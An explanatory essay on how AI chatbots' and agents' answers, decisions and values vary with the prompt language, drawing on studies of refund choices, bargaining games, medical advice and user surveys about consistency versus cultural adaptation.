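Users can disagree with a chatbot's advice, but they may not get that chance when an AI agent acts for them. *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with six models, each managing an imaginary user's appointments. The user has arrived for an appointment and is offered a partial refund for waiting longer, which the model must accept or decline on the user's behalf. The study varied the refund from €0.10 to €1,000 to estimate the price of an hour's wait, defined as the amount the model accepts half the time.

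| Model | English | French | Dutch | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €0.37 | €0.52 | €0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €6.14 | €1.72 | over €1,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €3.95 | €2.59 | €4.26 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €7.40 | €10.88 | €4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €90.32 | over €1,000 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €16.34 | €29.99 | €5.94 |

If the offer were €9, the language would change the likely decision for four of the six models. Claude would probably accept in Chinese and decline in the other three languages, while Llama would probably decline only in Chinese. The user could lose time or money as a result. Gemini would often make someone wait an hour for less than a euro, and Llama would usually turn down €1,000 for a Chinese-speaking user with nothing else to do that day.

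Language had by far the largest effect of anything Cedro and colleagues varied, including the user's gender and the type of appointment. They doubt that the models were adjusting for the cost of living, because the languages with higher prices don't correspond to the more expensive countries. But changing the prompt could also change the price a lot within English. Mixtral's price fell from €7.95 to €0.55 when the researchers asked it to reason before answering. In each other language, they tested only one version of the prompt, without reasoning, so part of each gap between languages may come from the wording. These models are old, and newer agents usually reason before they act, so the exact prices are probably out of date.

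### Agents that bargain

Language can also change how agents deal with each other. Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Bargaining*, ran 4,320 simulated games between pairs of older OpenAI and Anthropic models. They either told the agents to bargain only in Hindi, Punjabi or Gujarati, or gave no language instruction, in which case the agents used English.

In the ultimatum game, one agent proposes how to split a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Agents accepted 93.1% of the time in English, 86.7% in Punjabi and 84.4% in Gujarati. The Hindi rate, 88.3%, was too close to the English rate to rule out chance. First offers averaged 43 units in English and 38 in Punjabi. In a resource-trading game, agents exchanged about 16% more in the Indian languages than in English.

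The effect on the agents' earnings is much less clear. Neither side's payoff differed significantly between English and another language in any of the three games. The payoffs reported for the ultimatum game also seem inconsistent with its rules. In English they add up to about 98 units, but if the agents were dividing 100 units, as in the researchers' example, a 93% acceptance rate should have allowed no more than about 93. The best-supported conclusion is that language changed how the agents bargained, and that more deals fell through in two languages. A user whose agent fails to agree a price for a flat could lose the flat, but these games don't show that Punjabi speakers would end up poorer.

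Both agents in a game also used the same language, so the games don't show whether a Punjabi-speaking agent would do badly against an English-speaking one. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) also found that agents' preferred strategies shift with the prompt language, strongly for GPT-4o and hardly at all for a Mistral model. Mixtral, from the same company, was among the least stable models in the waiting-time experiment, so stability in one task doesn't reliably predict stability in another. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports large differences in cooperation between languages, but warns that its Arabic and Chinese prompts phrase the agents' objective differently from the others, so the instructions may cause some of the apparent effect of language in such games.

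### Who is most exposed

People who speak only one language can't compare a chatbot's answers across languages. The bakery owner who reads only Hindi will never see the Russian reply, and can't tell from a warm, fluent answer that a blunter one exists. People who speak only English have the same problem, but developers and researchers test models most thoroughly in English, so they are more likely to have found the faults there. The risk is greatest for people who also lack another source of advice, such as a doctor they can call or a friend who runs a business.

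Migrants face a different problem, because a chatbot may answer questions in their language with the rules of a country they have left. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short questions about public rules, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Chinese, without naming a country. With no further instructions, 42.9% of the Chinese answers from American companies' models were about China, compared with 0.4% of their English answers. When the researchers asked all seven models for a single answer, 74.5% of the English answers were about the United States and 53.3% of the Chinese answers were about China.

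A student from Shanghai who loses a job in Toronto could therefore get the wrong rules in both languages. She might miss a deadline or never learn of a benefit she could claim. Chinese speakers in Singapore or Malaysia, who may never have lived in China, run the same risk. Wang and Suresh measured only what the models assumed, and their prompts were bare phrases, which give a model less context than most real questions would. But people often write in a language other than the main language of the country they live in. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that 39% of the Australian conversations in a public collection were in languages other than English, though the collection may not represent Australian users in general.

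Bilingual people have the best chance of noticing a difference, but they then have to decide which answer to trust. Some answers also conflict by chance, even in the same language. At Wong's rates, someone who asks about the headache once in English and once in Hindi would get conflicting advice 30% of the time. Asking twice in English would produce a conflict 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), because the English answers vary more. The agreement between repeated Hindi answers could give users a false sense of certainty. A bilingual person might also follow whichever answer they prefer, such as the one that lets them avoid a hospital bill.

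### When a difference helps the user

Some differences help certain users but not others. In *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, Baluta (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same 12 prompts in six European languages. When a prompt asked for emotional support, all six responses recommended professional help, but only the German one included the telephone number of a crisis line. That number is more helpful than general advice to a person in Berlin, but it might be useless to a German speaker in Vienna, and users of the other five languages got no number.

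Giving everyone the same answer can also let people down. When Baluta asked how to honour an elderly relative who had died, the Romanian answers left out Orthodox customs such as the *parastas*, a memorial service, and read like a translation of general English advice. Baluta alone assessed the answers and ran each prompt just three times per language, so these are examples and not reliable estimates.

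Good medical advice can differ between countries. Bui and colleagues give the example of osteoporosis. American guidelines use a tool with about ten variables to estimate the risk of a fracture, while the German-speaking countries use one with more than fifty. They also describe a chatbot that advised Indian women on sexual and reproductive health. Some of its locally suitable answers lost marks on a standard test, one because its dietary advice did not match a list of fish sold in the United States. A researcher who treats the English or American answer as correct could therefore mistake good local advice for harm.

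Politeness can work in a similar way. If Hindi speakers expect praise before criticism, the bakery owner may understand that the remark about market research near the end is the main point. A blunter reply might have seemed rude and led her to stop reading.

### How to tell harm from a good fit

The most direct way to check whether advice differs because health systems differ is to vary the language and the patient's location separately. If health systems are the reason, the advice should change with the location and stay much the same when only the language changes. Wong's results don't fit this explanation, because the recommendations for patients in the United States still varied widely between languages. DeepSeek's therapist ratings don't fit it either, because the English rating was still 31 points higher when Jia and colleagues set the scene in China in both languages.

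A stable answer could still be wrong, so researchers also need a standard that doesn't come from the model. For the headache, doctors who practise where the patient lives could judge each recommendation without knowing which language it came from. A later study could record whether patients who followed the advice got care in time. For the waiting-time decisions, researchers could ask speakers of each language how much money they would accept for an hour of their time. If Dutch speakers typically wanted about €30 and English speakers about €11, Claude's prices would be close to its users' own.

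For the business plan, Anthropic proposes asking users about their wellbeing, their trust in Claude and the quality of their decisions, and comparing the answers with the values Claude expressed. This would be a useful start, but Hindi and Russian speakers differ in many other ways that could affect how their businesses do. For a stronger test within one language, researchers could give Hindi-speaking owners a plan with a known flaw, randomly assign them either Claude's usual warm feedback or a blunter version, and ask them to name the plan's biggest weakness. The warmth would be harmful if owners who read the warm version missed the problem with the 300 loaves more often, even if they liked the feedback better, but it would be only a courtesy if both groups named the problem equally often.

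## Do people want the same answer in every language?

Hardly anyone has asked users whether they want a chatbot's answers to change with the language. The most direct survey was of professionals and covered only medical answers. About 54% of those working in medicine and 61% of those in language technology wanted the answer to stay the same, compared with 19% of anthropologists. In public forums, people in several countries have favoured AI tailored to their culture, but they may not want the tailoring to depend on the language they type in.

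In July 2026, Anthropic said it did not know what kinds of variation Claude's users want. The company's constitution for Claude lists values such as warmth, caution and honesty, but it doesn't specify how they should vary between languages. Anthropic thinks that to decide this, it would have to understand the views of each language's speakers and weigh those views against each other.

The evidence in this section is mostly about what people say they want. None of the studies showed people answers to the same question in two languages and asked which they would rather receive.

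### A forced choice about medical answers

Bui and colleagues surveyed 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States: 170 in medicine, 121 in natural language processing (NLP, the field that builds language technology) and 57 in anthropology. The survey explained that AI systems sometimes answer the same medical question differently in different languages. It then asked which of two positions people would be more inclined to support:

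1. Language should not influence the answer, which should rest only on current scientific knowledge.
2. Language is part of cultural identity, and cultures have their own concepts of illness and healing. The answer should therefore follow the medical practices of the culture to which the language belongs.

People could also write in a different view. Bui and colleagues assigned these replies to one of the two positions when they could and left out the rest, which made up less than 5%.

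In every country, at least 75% of anthropologists chose adaptation. Medical and NLP professionals were divided. Among medical professionals, 65% chose consistency in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States. Of the medical and NLP groups, only the German medical group had a majority too large to be explained by chance.

The gap between American and German medical professionals is barely statistically significant. Based on the published percentages, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time, and a strict correction for comparing three pairs of countries would set the threshold at 1.7%. Bui and colleagues suggest that American medicine pays more attention to cultural differences. They show that the share of medical research articles dealing with culture is highest in the United States, followed by Spain and then Germany, the same order as support for adaptation.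 But any two rankings of three countries will match by chance one time in six, so this is weak evidence for their explanation.

### Problems with the question

A doctor would find it hard to reject the first option, because voting against it looks like voting against science. Nearly half of the medical professionals rejected it anyway, which suggests that many of them have real doubts about giving the same answer everywhere.

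The second option has the opposite problem, because it ties the answer to the language of the question. The patient in San Francisco who writes in Hindi would get advice based on Indian practice. A doctor who wants advice to follow the health system where the patient lives might reject this option and be counted as supporting consistency. So the 54% may include many people who would be happy for answers to vary by location.

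The two options also merge what a chatbot says with how it says it. Sixty people left comments at the end of the survey, and 44 of the comments were relevant. The most common theme, in 13 of them, was that the medical content should stay the same while its wording and tone adapt to the reader. Eight people pointed out that language and culture are different, and seven worried that adaptation could introduce harmful bias. People who leave comments may not be typical, but these replies suggest that some of the disagreement would disappear if the survey had separate questions about content and manner.

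The respondents were also a broader group than "experts" implies. Bui and colleagues recruited them through professional networks and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of the 170 people in the medical group, 32 had no qualification above school or vocational level, and some expected to graduate as late as 2030. Only 16 of the 121 people in the NLP group had a doctorate. To confirm that they worked in NLP, respondents had to complete the title of a famous paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, which many programmers outside the field could also do.

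More importantly, nobody answered as a patient. Patients may care more than doctors about whether advice fits their family life or beliefs, or they may care more about getting the best treatment available anywhere. All three countries are also rich and Western. Bui and colleagues expect more support for adaptation where traditional medicine plays a larger role, which is plausible but untested.

It is also unclear how far the results apply outside medicine. Doctors who disagree about a treatment can look to clinical evidence, but no trial will show whether the woman with the job offer should put her salary or her parents first. People might accept more variation between languages on such questions because there is no correct answer, or less because they don't want a chatbot to guess their values from their language.

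### Models as stand-ins for respondents

Surveys are slow and expensive, so a developer might ask a model what users want instead. Bui and colleagues tested this approach by giving their survey to 11 open models. They assigned each model personas, such as a medical professional working in Spain, and had it answer 20 times for each combination of profession, country and language.

| Profession | People choosing consistency | Models choosing consistency |
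|---|---|---|
| Anthropology | 19% | 16% |
| Medicine | 54% | 84% |
| NLP | 61% | 80% |

The models came close for anthropologists, whose views are fairly uniform and easy to guess from the profession. They did much worse for the two divided professions, where they predicted a large majority although opinion was split. A developer who relied on them would conclude that medical professionals mostly agreed on the question.

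The models also reversed the difference between Americans and Germans. Among real people, Germans favoured consistency more than Americans did. But when prompted in English, models playing an American medical professional chose consistency 96% of the time, and models playing a German one chose it 81% of the time.

A developer who asked some models whether users want consistency or adaptation would get an answer that depended on the language of the question. Without a persona, Aya Expanse, a multilingual model from the Canadian company Cohere, chose adaptation in all 20 runs in English and all 20 in German, but consistency in all 20 in Spanish. Google's small Gemma 4 E4B chose consistency in 18 of 20 runs in English, but in 4 in German and 3 in Spanish.

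### What the public has said about tailored AI

Meta has consulted ordinary people through discussion forums run with Stanford University. In October 2024, 887 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey considered how AI agents should behave. They read about the pros and cons of 19 proposals, discussed them in small groups in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic, and asked experts questions (Stanford CDDRL, *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*).

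According to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, participants were more supportive of agents tailored to a culture or region than of standardised ones. Because participants had time to hear objections, this is better evidence of considered opinion than a quick survey would be. A control group of 1,033 people completed the surveys without any discussion, which helps researchers tell whether the discussion changed people's minds (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2025).

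However, Meta's summary gives the direction of the preference but not its size, and "tailored" could mean an agent that knows the dates of Turkish public holidays or one that gives Turkish users different advice about ageing parents. Many people who like the first might object to the second. Meta also has a commercial interest in the result, which it presents as support for its plans for personalised AI.

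Meta and several other companies, including Microsoft and Cohere, held another forum in November 2025. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists 503 participants from India and the United States. The participants again supported agents that adapt to culture, but the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that they preferred agents to ask users about their norms rather than assume them. Participants in the 2024 forum had also wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before answering.

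This preference counts against the way chatbots' answers vary now. A model that gives more weight to family because the prompt is in Hindi relies on an unstated assumption about the user. The woman with the job offer can't correct a wrong assumption that she doesn't know about, but she could if the chatbot first asked how much her parents expect her to be nearby.

### What people want AI to leave alone

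The largest survey in this area was mainly about how AI depicts cultures. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) reports answers that Google researchers collected from 5,629 people in 13 countries between September 2024 and January 2025. One question was whether any aspects of the respondent's culture should never appear in generative AI tools, limits the researchers call "redlines".

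| Country | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameroon | 43% | 34% | 23% |
| United Arab Emirates | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| Italy | 41% | 32% | 28% |
| India | 39% | 39% | 21% |
| Indonesia | 35% | 43% | 22% |
| Japan | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Nigeria | 34% | 45% | 22% |
| Germany | 33% | 37% | 30% |
| United States | 32% | 35% | 33% |
| France | 29% | 37% | 34% |
| Brazil | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| South Korea | 28% | 43% | 29% |
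| Mexico | 23% | 41% | 36% |

In all 13 countries surveyed by Van Liemt and colleagues, a sizeable minority said some parts of culture should be off limits to AI. No country had a majority for yes, and in eight of them more people said no than yes, so the figures don't support the "significant global consensus" that the researchers see. The figure for Cameroon comes from only 56 people.

When the researchers asked those people for examples, some in every country mentioned religion, including prayers, sacred texts and rituals. Some Germans named Hitler and some Americans named slavery. Other replies were complaints about quality more than calls for a ban. One person in India wanted no stereotypical representations of the country, and one in Brazil objected to AI showing samba and Carnival commercially and out of context. A careful answer might satisfy these two, but it would not satisfy someone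 who thinks AI should never reproduce a prayer.

The survey also asked whether AI that is unsure how to depict part of a culture should add a disclaimer, offer several versions and let the user choose, or decline. Van Liemt and colleagues do not report how many people chose each option, but they do report that participants considered inaccurate results more harmful than no result, which suggests some tolerance for refusals. But refusing to give advice could leave the woman with the job offer without help, whereas most users lose little when AI refuses to draw a sacred ritual.

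Another part of the survey shows how little such questions reveal about values. It asked people to say in their own words which artefacts, practices or other attributes of their culture they considered most important. *Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) sorted the replies from nine of the countries into categories. On average, 45% of the labels were for architecture and physical spaces, 14% for customs and 7% for cuisine. Values, norms, beliefs and morality together made up less than 7%.

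People may hold values that they don't think to mention when a survey asks about "artefacts". But a chatbot could satisfy many of the wishes in these replies by describing the right temples and dishes, while still giving everyone the same advice to take the job.

The same study compared people's replies with how three models described each country. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku matched the replies less closely for countries culturally further from the United States, while Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no clear trend. Developers can learn from this that some models describe certain cultures differently from the people who live in them, but not what to put in an answer. For example, an Italian may name the Colosseum as an important part of Italian culture but have no use for it in advice about a rent dispute.

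### Disagreement within a country

A developer who wanted to give each group the answer it prefers would run into disagreement inside every group. The medical professionals in Bui and colleagues' survey give an idea of the scale. If a developer applied consistency everywhere, about 54% of them would get the policy they chose, counting the three countries equally. If the developer followed the majority in each country, with consistency in Germany and Spain and adaptation in the United States, the share would be

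(65% + 53% + 57%) / 3 ≈ 58%.

Setting the policy separately for each country would satisfy only about 5 more people in every 100. Another 42 would still get a policy they voted against, because most of the disagreement is between colleagues in the same country.

Similarly, a developer who decided that answers in Japanese should put more weight on family would be relying on a stereotype that the Google survey doesn't support. The survey asked people to pick the three social identities, out of 19, that matter most when they think about culture. Among Americans, 48% chose family, compared with 18% of people in Japan and 18% in Indonesia. The question was about what defines a culture, so the results don't show that Americans would turn down more jobs to stay near their parents. About half of Americans also left family out, so no single answer would suit them either.

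National averages hide much of this variation, as van Liemt and colleagues acknowledge. They may also miss whole groups of people. The paper's demographic table lists no Nigerian respondents over 34, so statistical weighting cannot supply the views of older Nigerians. The survey was only in English in India and Nigeria, which excluded the people most likely to use a chatbot in another language.

Researchers have also built public datasets of people's feedback on chatbot answers, such as PRISM, which aims to capture preferences across cultures. In principle, these datasets can show whether people in one country agree about which answer is better. Van Liemt and colleagues object that PRISM and similar projects usually focus on aspects of culture that researchers defined in advance. A rating shows only which answer a person likes. Someone who prefers the family-first answer might want everyone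 to receive it, or might think other people should get whatever suits them.

The way developers use such ratings can hide the disagreement too. Suppose 60% of the Hindi speakers who rate answers about the job prefer the career-first version. If preference training marks the more popular answer as better, it will push the model towards that version for all Hindi speakers, including those who prefer the other one.

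### Why people switch to English

Some users already respond to differences between languages by switching languages. Cohere's *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026) describes an online survey of 81 people from more than 22 countries. English was not the main language for 83% of them. Of that group, 89.5%, or about 60 people, said they switch away from their main language when they use AI, most often to English. Their main reason was that they expected better and more accurate answers. In the whole sample, 63% said AI had violated their cultural norms at least once.

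This is weak evidence about users in general. Cohere, which sells language models, recruited volunteers through social media and research communities. Half of them worked in technology or engineering, most were fully fluent in English, and 85% used AI at least daily. People who had been annoyed by a chatbot's cultural mistakes were probably more likely to respond. People who don't know English, and so can't switch to it, were probably almost absent, although the quality gap affects them most.

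Some of the reported figures also sound stronger than they are. Cohere reports that 67% expressed "moderate to strong agreement" that AI would marginalise their culture or reduce it to stereotypes. That figure includes everyone who answered 3 or higher on a scale from 1 to 5, even though 3 is the midpoint.

The specific complaints are about local knowledge and tone. One person could not find out in Kajkavian, a variety of Croatian, whether the number 11 tram was running, though questions in English about a Toronto metro line worked even when they used its local nicknames. Someone in Egypt got unrealistic estimates of what a wedding costs. A German respondent complained about formality and grammatical gender. Fixing these problems would not require the model to hold different values in different languages.

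Other complaints relate more closely to values. Several people said that chatbots gave Western accounts of history in languages such as Korean, Hindi or Egyptian Arabic. Others said that answers to prompts in Hindi or Punjabi assumed Western social norms. These users had chosen their own language and still received an outlook they considered foreign, so for them the answers varied too little between languages.

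Switching to English is therefore weak evidence of whose values people want. A user might switch to get more accurate information and also get answers that reflect different values. If the woman with the job offer writes in English because she expects better information about contracts, she may also get advice that focuses more on her career, even if she wouldn't have chosen that focus.

### Liking an answer and benefiting from it

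Even a perfect survey of users would not show whether the answers they prefer are good for them. Bui and colleagues cite a study that concluded it was "better to ask in English" about health without checking whether the English answers were more useful to the people asking. The people in Cohere's survey who switch languages act on a similar belief.

People usually judge an answer when they read it, before they know how things turn out and without seeing the alternatives. A patient whose chatbot suggests a clinic visit for a two-week headache may be relieved and rate the answer highly, but will learn only later whether the advice was right. A patient told to go to the emergency room may resent the cost and the wait, even if the scan finds something serious.

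Trust is also a poor guide, since people may trust a chatbot less simply because it opposes them, as in the experiment on preparing for a discussion. High trust could mean that the chatbot gives sound advice or only that it agrees with the user.

The bakery plan shows how ratings and benefits could point in opposite directions. Suppose the proposed experiment with warm and blunt feedback for Hindi-speaking owners gave these invented results:

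| Feedback | Owners who liked it | Owners who noticed the unchecked sales figure |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 80% | 40% |
| Blunt | 60% | 70% |

A developer who looked only at the ratings would choose the warm version. Preference training on those ratings would make the model even warmer, and more owners might sign a lease without checking whether they can sell 300 loaves a day.

Preferences still matter. People can reasonably ask to be treated politely whether or not it improves their decisions, so if both versions worked equally well, the owners' preference would be a good enough reason to choose the warm one.

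Researchers can check how advice about a bakery or a headache turned out. Advice about the job offer is harder to assess, because they can't tell from the woman's salary and her parents' health how much each should have counted. Her own judgement has to be a large part of the standard, but a rating given straight after reading one answer is a poor measure of it. Researchers could instead show her both the career-first and the family-first answer, ask which considerations matter to her, and ask months later whether the advice helped her give them proper weight. Her later judgement would have flaws too, since people tend to defend choices they have already made, but unlike an immediate rating, it would be based on seeing both answers and living with the decision.

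## Which answers should stay the same, and which may vary?

A chatbot should give the same facts in every language. Its practical advice may need to depend on where the user lives, and its advice about personal choices may need to depend on what the user cares about. The prompt language is weak evidence of either, so by itself it justifies little more than a change in style. This conclusion rests on arguments about fairness and usefulness. The evidence in this section comes from model outputs, written policies and laws, and none of it shows which approach leaves users better off.

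### The case for consistency

Two people who ask the same question in different languages deserve equally good answers. Neither should get less urgent medical advice or a softer verdict on a business plan because of their language. Bui and colleagues describe a health test whose makers translated English reference answers into other languages and treated departures from those answers as potentially dangerous.

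But identical answers can serve some people worse than others. The chatbot for Indian women described earlier also lost marks because its breastfeeding advice, though suitable for India, left out American federal law. Adding the law would have raised its score without helping the women. A supporter of consistency can accept this and still argue that the advice should depend on where a woman lives, so that women in India get the same advice whether they write in English or another language.

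A slant that is the same in every language is at least as hard for users to see as one that varies, and developers can miss it too when the answers match, as DeepSeek's answers about China showed. This weakens another argument for consistency, that users can't correct for a slant they can't see.

Consistency also protects people who switch languages. If the woman with the job offer asks in English at work and in Hindi at home, her parents and the offer are the same both times. Bilingual people may weigh values differently in their two languages, so a different answer might suit her frame of mind. But a chatbot can't tell whether she chose Hindi because she was thinking about her family or because her phone's keyboard was already set to it.

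### The case for adaptation

Norms and institutions differ between countries, so giving the same answer in every language means choosing which country's to follow. Bui and colleagues describe two medical tests that extended a Spanish licensing exam to four languages. The test makers kept the Spanish doctors' answers as correct in every language and did not consult doctors in other countries.

The same can happen with values. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) points out that specific groups write the principles that developers train models to follow, so the models may reflect those groups' cultural perspectives. On this view, making a chatbot express the same values in every language would spread one group's outlook more efficiently.

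The best reply is that adapting answers to each language also imposes a culture, but a different one for each language. A model that puts family first in Hindi applies the majority's view, or its estimate of that view, even to Hindi speakers who disagree. Some of them may have turned to a chatbot because nobody around them would discuss the alternative. For example, a daughter whose relatives all expect her to give up her job gains little from a chatbot that agrees with them.

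The cases for consistency and for adaptation conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mainly a case against changing answers based on language, and the second is mainly a case against giving everyone a single default. A chatbot can avoid most of both objections by responding to what users say about their circumstances and values. Users who don't mention these are harder to handle, because the developer has to pick a default for them.

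### Opposite readings of a language effect

Researchers disagree about whether a language effect is a good sign. Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, asked four models in English and Chinese whether they agreed with 281 statements from a debating website. They scored the answers on psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, such as acceptance of unequal power. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 each changed significantly on two dimensions. Negru and colleagues call this normal, since a model may be aligned somewhat differently for each language and its culture. In most other cases they found no significant change, which they call "potentially concerning" because it suggests the models show everyone the same cultural profile.

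Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, treat a change in a model's answers between languages as a failure to follow instructions when the model has been told who the user is. Their example is a British user who asks about literature and gets Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish. They told three open models to answer as a person from a named country, then asked them, in eight languages, multiple-choice questions about everyday culture. The models' average agreement between languages was 0.32, 0.42 and 0.62, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

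Much of this disagreement comes from how the studies were set up. Negru and colleagues told the models nothing about the user, so language was the only clue. Resck and colleagues supplied a nationality, and they accept adaptation on questions that depend on the place. A developer could satisfy both groups by using language as a hint until the user provides a better one.

Negru and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt the hint. DeepSeek-R1 was less accepting of unequal power in Chinese than in English (−0.43 against −0.22, on a scale from −2 to 2), although surveys find more acceptance of it among people in China than in the United States. A language effect that runs opposite to the survey difference doesn't adapt the answer to anyone. Consistent answers can also serve users poorly. Resck and colleagues note that a model that gives a Mexican user the typical American answer in all eight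 languages is perfectly consistent but still ignores who the user is.

### Consensus and plural views

One way to choose a default is to ask whether the question has a settled answer. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* proposes classifying each issue in two steps before judging an answer to it. The first step separates global issues from those that depend on a region's culture, law or history. The second separates issues on which people within that scope broadly agree because of law, science or ethical convention (*consensus*) from those on which they legitimately disagree (*pluralism*). The wrongness of slavery is a global consensus, while the legal drinking age is settled only within each country. People legitimately disagree about whether adult children should live near their parents.

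On a consensus issue, a good answer should keep to the accepted position, make no excuses for misconduct and avoid hidden bias in its choice of facts. On a plural issue, it should respect local laws and sensitivities and cover the main perspectives without promoting one of them.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wanted its models to behave, made a similar distinction. Models were to follow the evidence on factual questions. On moral questions such as euthanasia, they were to describe laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. However, they were to say clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. The firm answers are based on evidence and human rights, not on what people in a region agree about.

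That difference matters because someone has to decide when a consensus exists. If a country bans homosexuality and most people there support the ban, this could count as a regional consensus under the sorting rule, and the model would have to stick to that consensus when a gay user asks for advice. If the developer considers views worldwide instead, people disagree, and the same user gets a balanced answer. A government that silences its critics can also make a contested view look settled. Limiting firm answers to well-supported facts and basic rights avoids much of this problem. That limit is still a choice of values, and some governments would reject it, but a developer can state it openly and apply it to every country.

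### How well models make the judgement

The same paper tested whether models can judge answers by these standards. Native speakers labelled 4,750 question-and-answer pairs in 14 languages as appropriate or inappropriate, with two people per language and a third to settle disagreements. Ten leading models then judged the same pairs. They matched the human labels 69% to 76% of the time when given only a definition, and 74% to 83% when given a detailed checklist.

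These scores are less impressive than they look. The published figures imply that about 65% of the answers were inappropriate, so a model that rejected every answer would have scored about 65%. With the checklist, GPT-5.2 rejected 63% of the acceptable answers. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best overall score, but its scores ranged from 74% in Vietnamese to 89% in Arabic. Some of that variation may come from the test, because the researchers collected different questions in each language.

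The scores also measure the final verdict on an answer, not how often a model would sort an issue correctly. The analysis of mistakes gives a more direct clue, since GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes required several perspectives on topics that were broadly settled in the local culture or law. A chatbot that made this mistake in conversation would present a settled matter as an open debate. Developers therefore can't yet rely on a model to sort issues equally well in every language.

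### How a drug acts, and when to get screened

For some questions, it is easy to tell what should stay the same and what may vary. Ibuprofen relieves pain by blocking enzymes that the body uses to make prostaglandins, which are involved in pain and inflammation, and a chatbot should give that explanation in every language. It may give less detail if the user asks for a simpler account, or more if the user writes like a pharmacist. Drug names may vary with the user's country, since Americans know paracetamol as acetaminophen.

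Some supporters of traditional medicine would object that this treats one system of knowledge as the only one. Bui and colleagues describe a Chinese medical test whose makers argue that tests translated from English overlook traditional Chinese medicine. A chatbot can explain how that tradition understands pain if the user wants to know, and say whose view it is describing, but it shouldn't change its account of what the tablet does.

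National screening guidelines are different because the recommendation itself may vary by country. Suppose a 47-year-old has moved from a country where bowel cancer screening starts at 50 to one where it starts at 45. If she writes in her old country's language and the chatbot assumes she lives there, it will tell her to wait three years for a test she could have now. The answer should depend on where she gets her healthcare. If she hasn't said, the chatbot can ask, or state which country its answer assumes.

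Some doctors would object that patients should hear the recommendation with the best evidence, wherever they live. The chatbot can answer much of this objection by giving the local rule and adding that other countries start screening earlier. However, Bui and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which ChatGPT did not reliably give the right bowel cancer screening advice for each country.

### Whether a government is autocratic

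A chatbot should tell every user the same thing about whether a country holds competitive elections and whether its newspapers can criticise its leaders, because these facts don't depend on who is asking. The amount of background may vary, since someone who grew up in the country needs less explanation of its institutions. The chatbot can learn from what the user says whether they grew up there.

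The most obvious objection to calling a government autocratic comes from that government. A more serious objection is that people disagree about what counts as "autocratic" and outsiders apply the label selectively. The chatbot can respond by stating its definition, applying it consistently to every country and reporting where experts disagree. It can also explain how the government describes itself, as long as it makes clear that the description is the government's own.

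The 2025 *Model Spec* gave a related example, a question about the story of Tiananmen Square. An acceptable answer described the 1989 protests and massacre and China's censorship of the subject. An unacceptable one described the square as a symbol of national pride without mentioning the killings. Every sentence in the second answer could be true, so checking individual facts would not catch the omission.

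### How bluntly to criticise a draft

How a chatbot criticises may vary more than anything else in these examples. It can open with praise, phrase a criticism as a question or use a more formal pronoun, but it should report the same serious flaws and reach the same overall judgement. It should tell both owners of the bakery that nobody has checked whether they can sell 300 loaves a day.

A user's request, such as "be harsh", is the best evidence of the manner they want. When the user shares a draft, its purpose matters too, since a beginner's first story and a grant application due tomorrow call for different treatment. The language of the prompt is a reasonable starting point for manner because politeness conventions differ between languages, and a wrong guess is easy to notice and correct.

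A Russian speaker who wants encouragement could still object to getting blunt answers by default, and a Hindi speaker could object that the praise misled her. Anthropic allows that Claude may be responding to each language's conversational norms, or may match the company's intentions better in some languages than in others. In the second case, some users are getting worse service.

### Whether to care for a parent at home

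When a user asks about caring for a parent at home, advice on practical matters, such as the cost of a carer and the right to take leave from work, should depend on where the family lives. How much weight to give duty, career and the parent's own wishes should depend on the user, and the best evidence is what she says about them. Her nationality is some evidence of which services are available but much weaker evidence of her values, and her language is weaker evidence still.

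People could object for several reasons. Her brother might ask in another language and be told that a care home is reasonable, which would seem unfair to both of them. If the chatbot follows tradition, it may press daughters to do work that nobody asks of sons. If it lists the options and leaves the choice to her, it may still favour one culture.

When a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, the 2025 *Model Spec* approves of an answer that begins by telling her that only she can decide. The same words would be odd in a family where parents and siblings expect to decide about care together. Bui and colleagues cite workshops in Latin America whose organisers wanted health chatbots to consider the family as a decision-making unit. A better default would be to ask who else has a say, which respects a shared decision without assuming one.

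### What developers have written

Developers' published policies settle some of these questions. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, including that people from many ethical traditions should find Claude "nuanced, sensible, open-minded, and culturally savvy" (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*). That aim seems to favour answers that many people could accept over a separate answer for each tradition. But the constitution does not specify how Claude's values should vary by language, and Anthropic describes its measurements as a first step towards deciding which differences are reasonable and which it should address in training.

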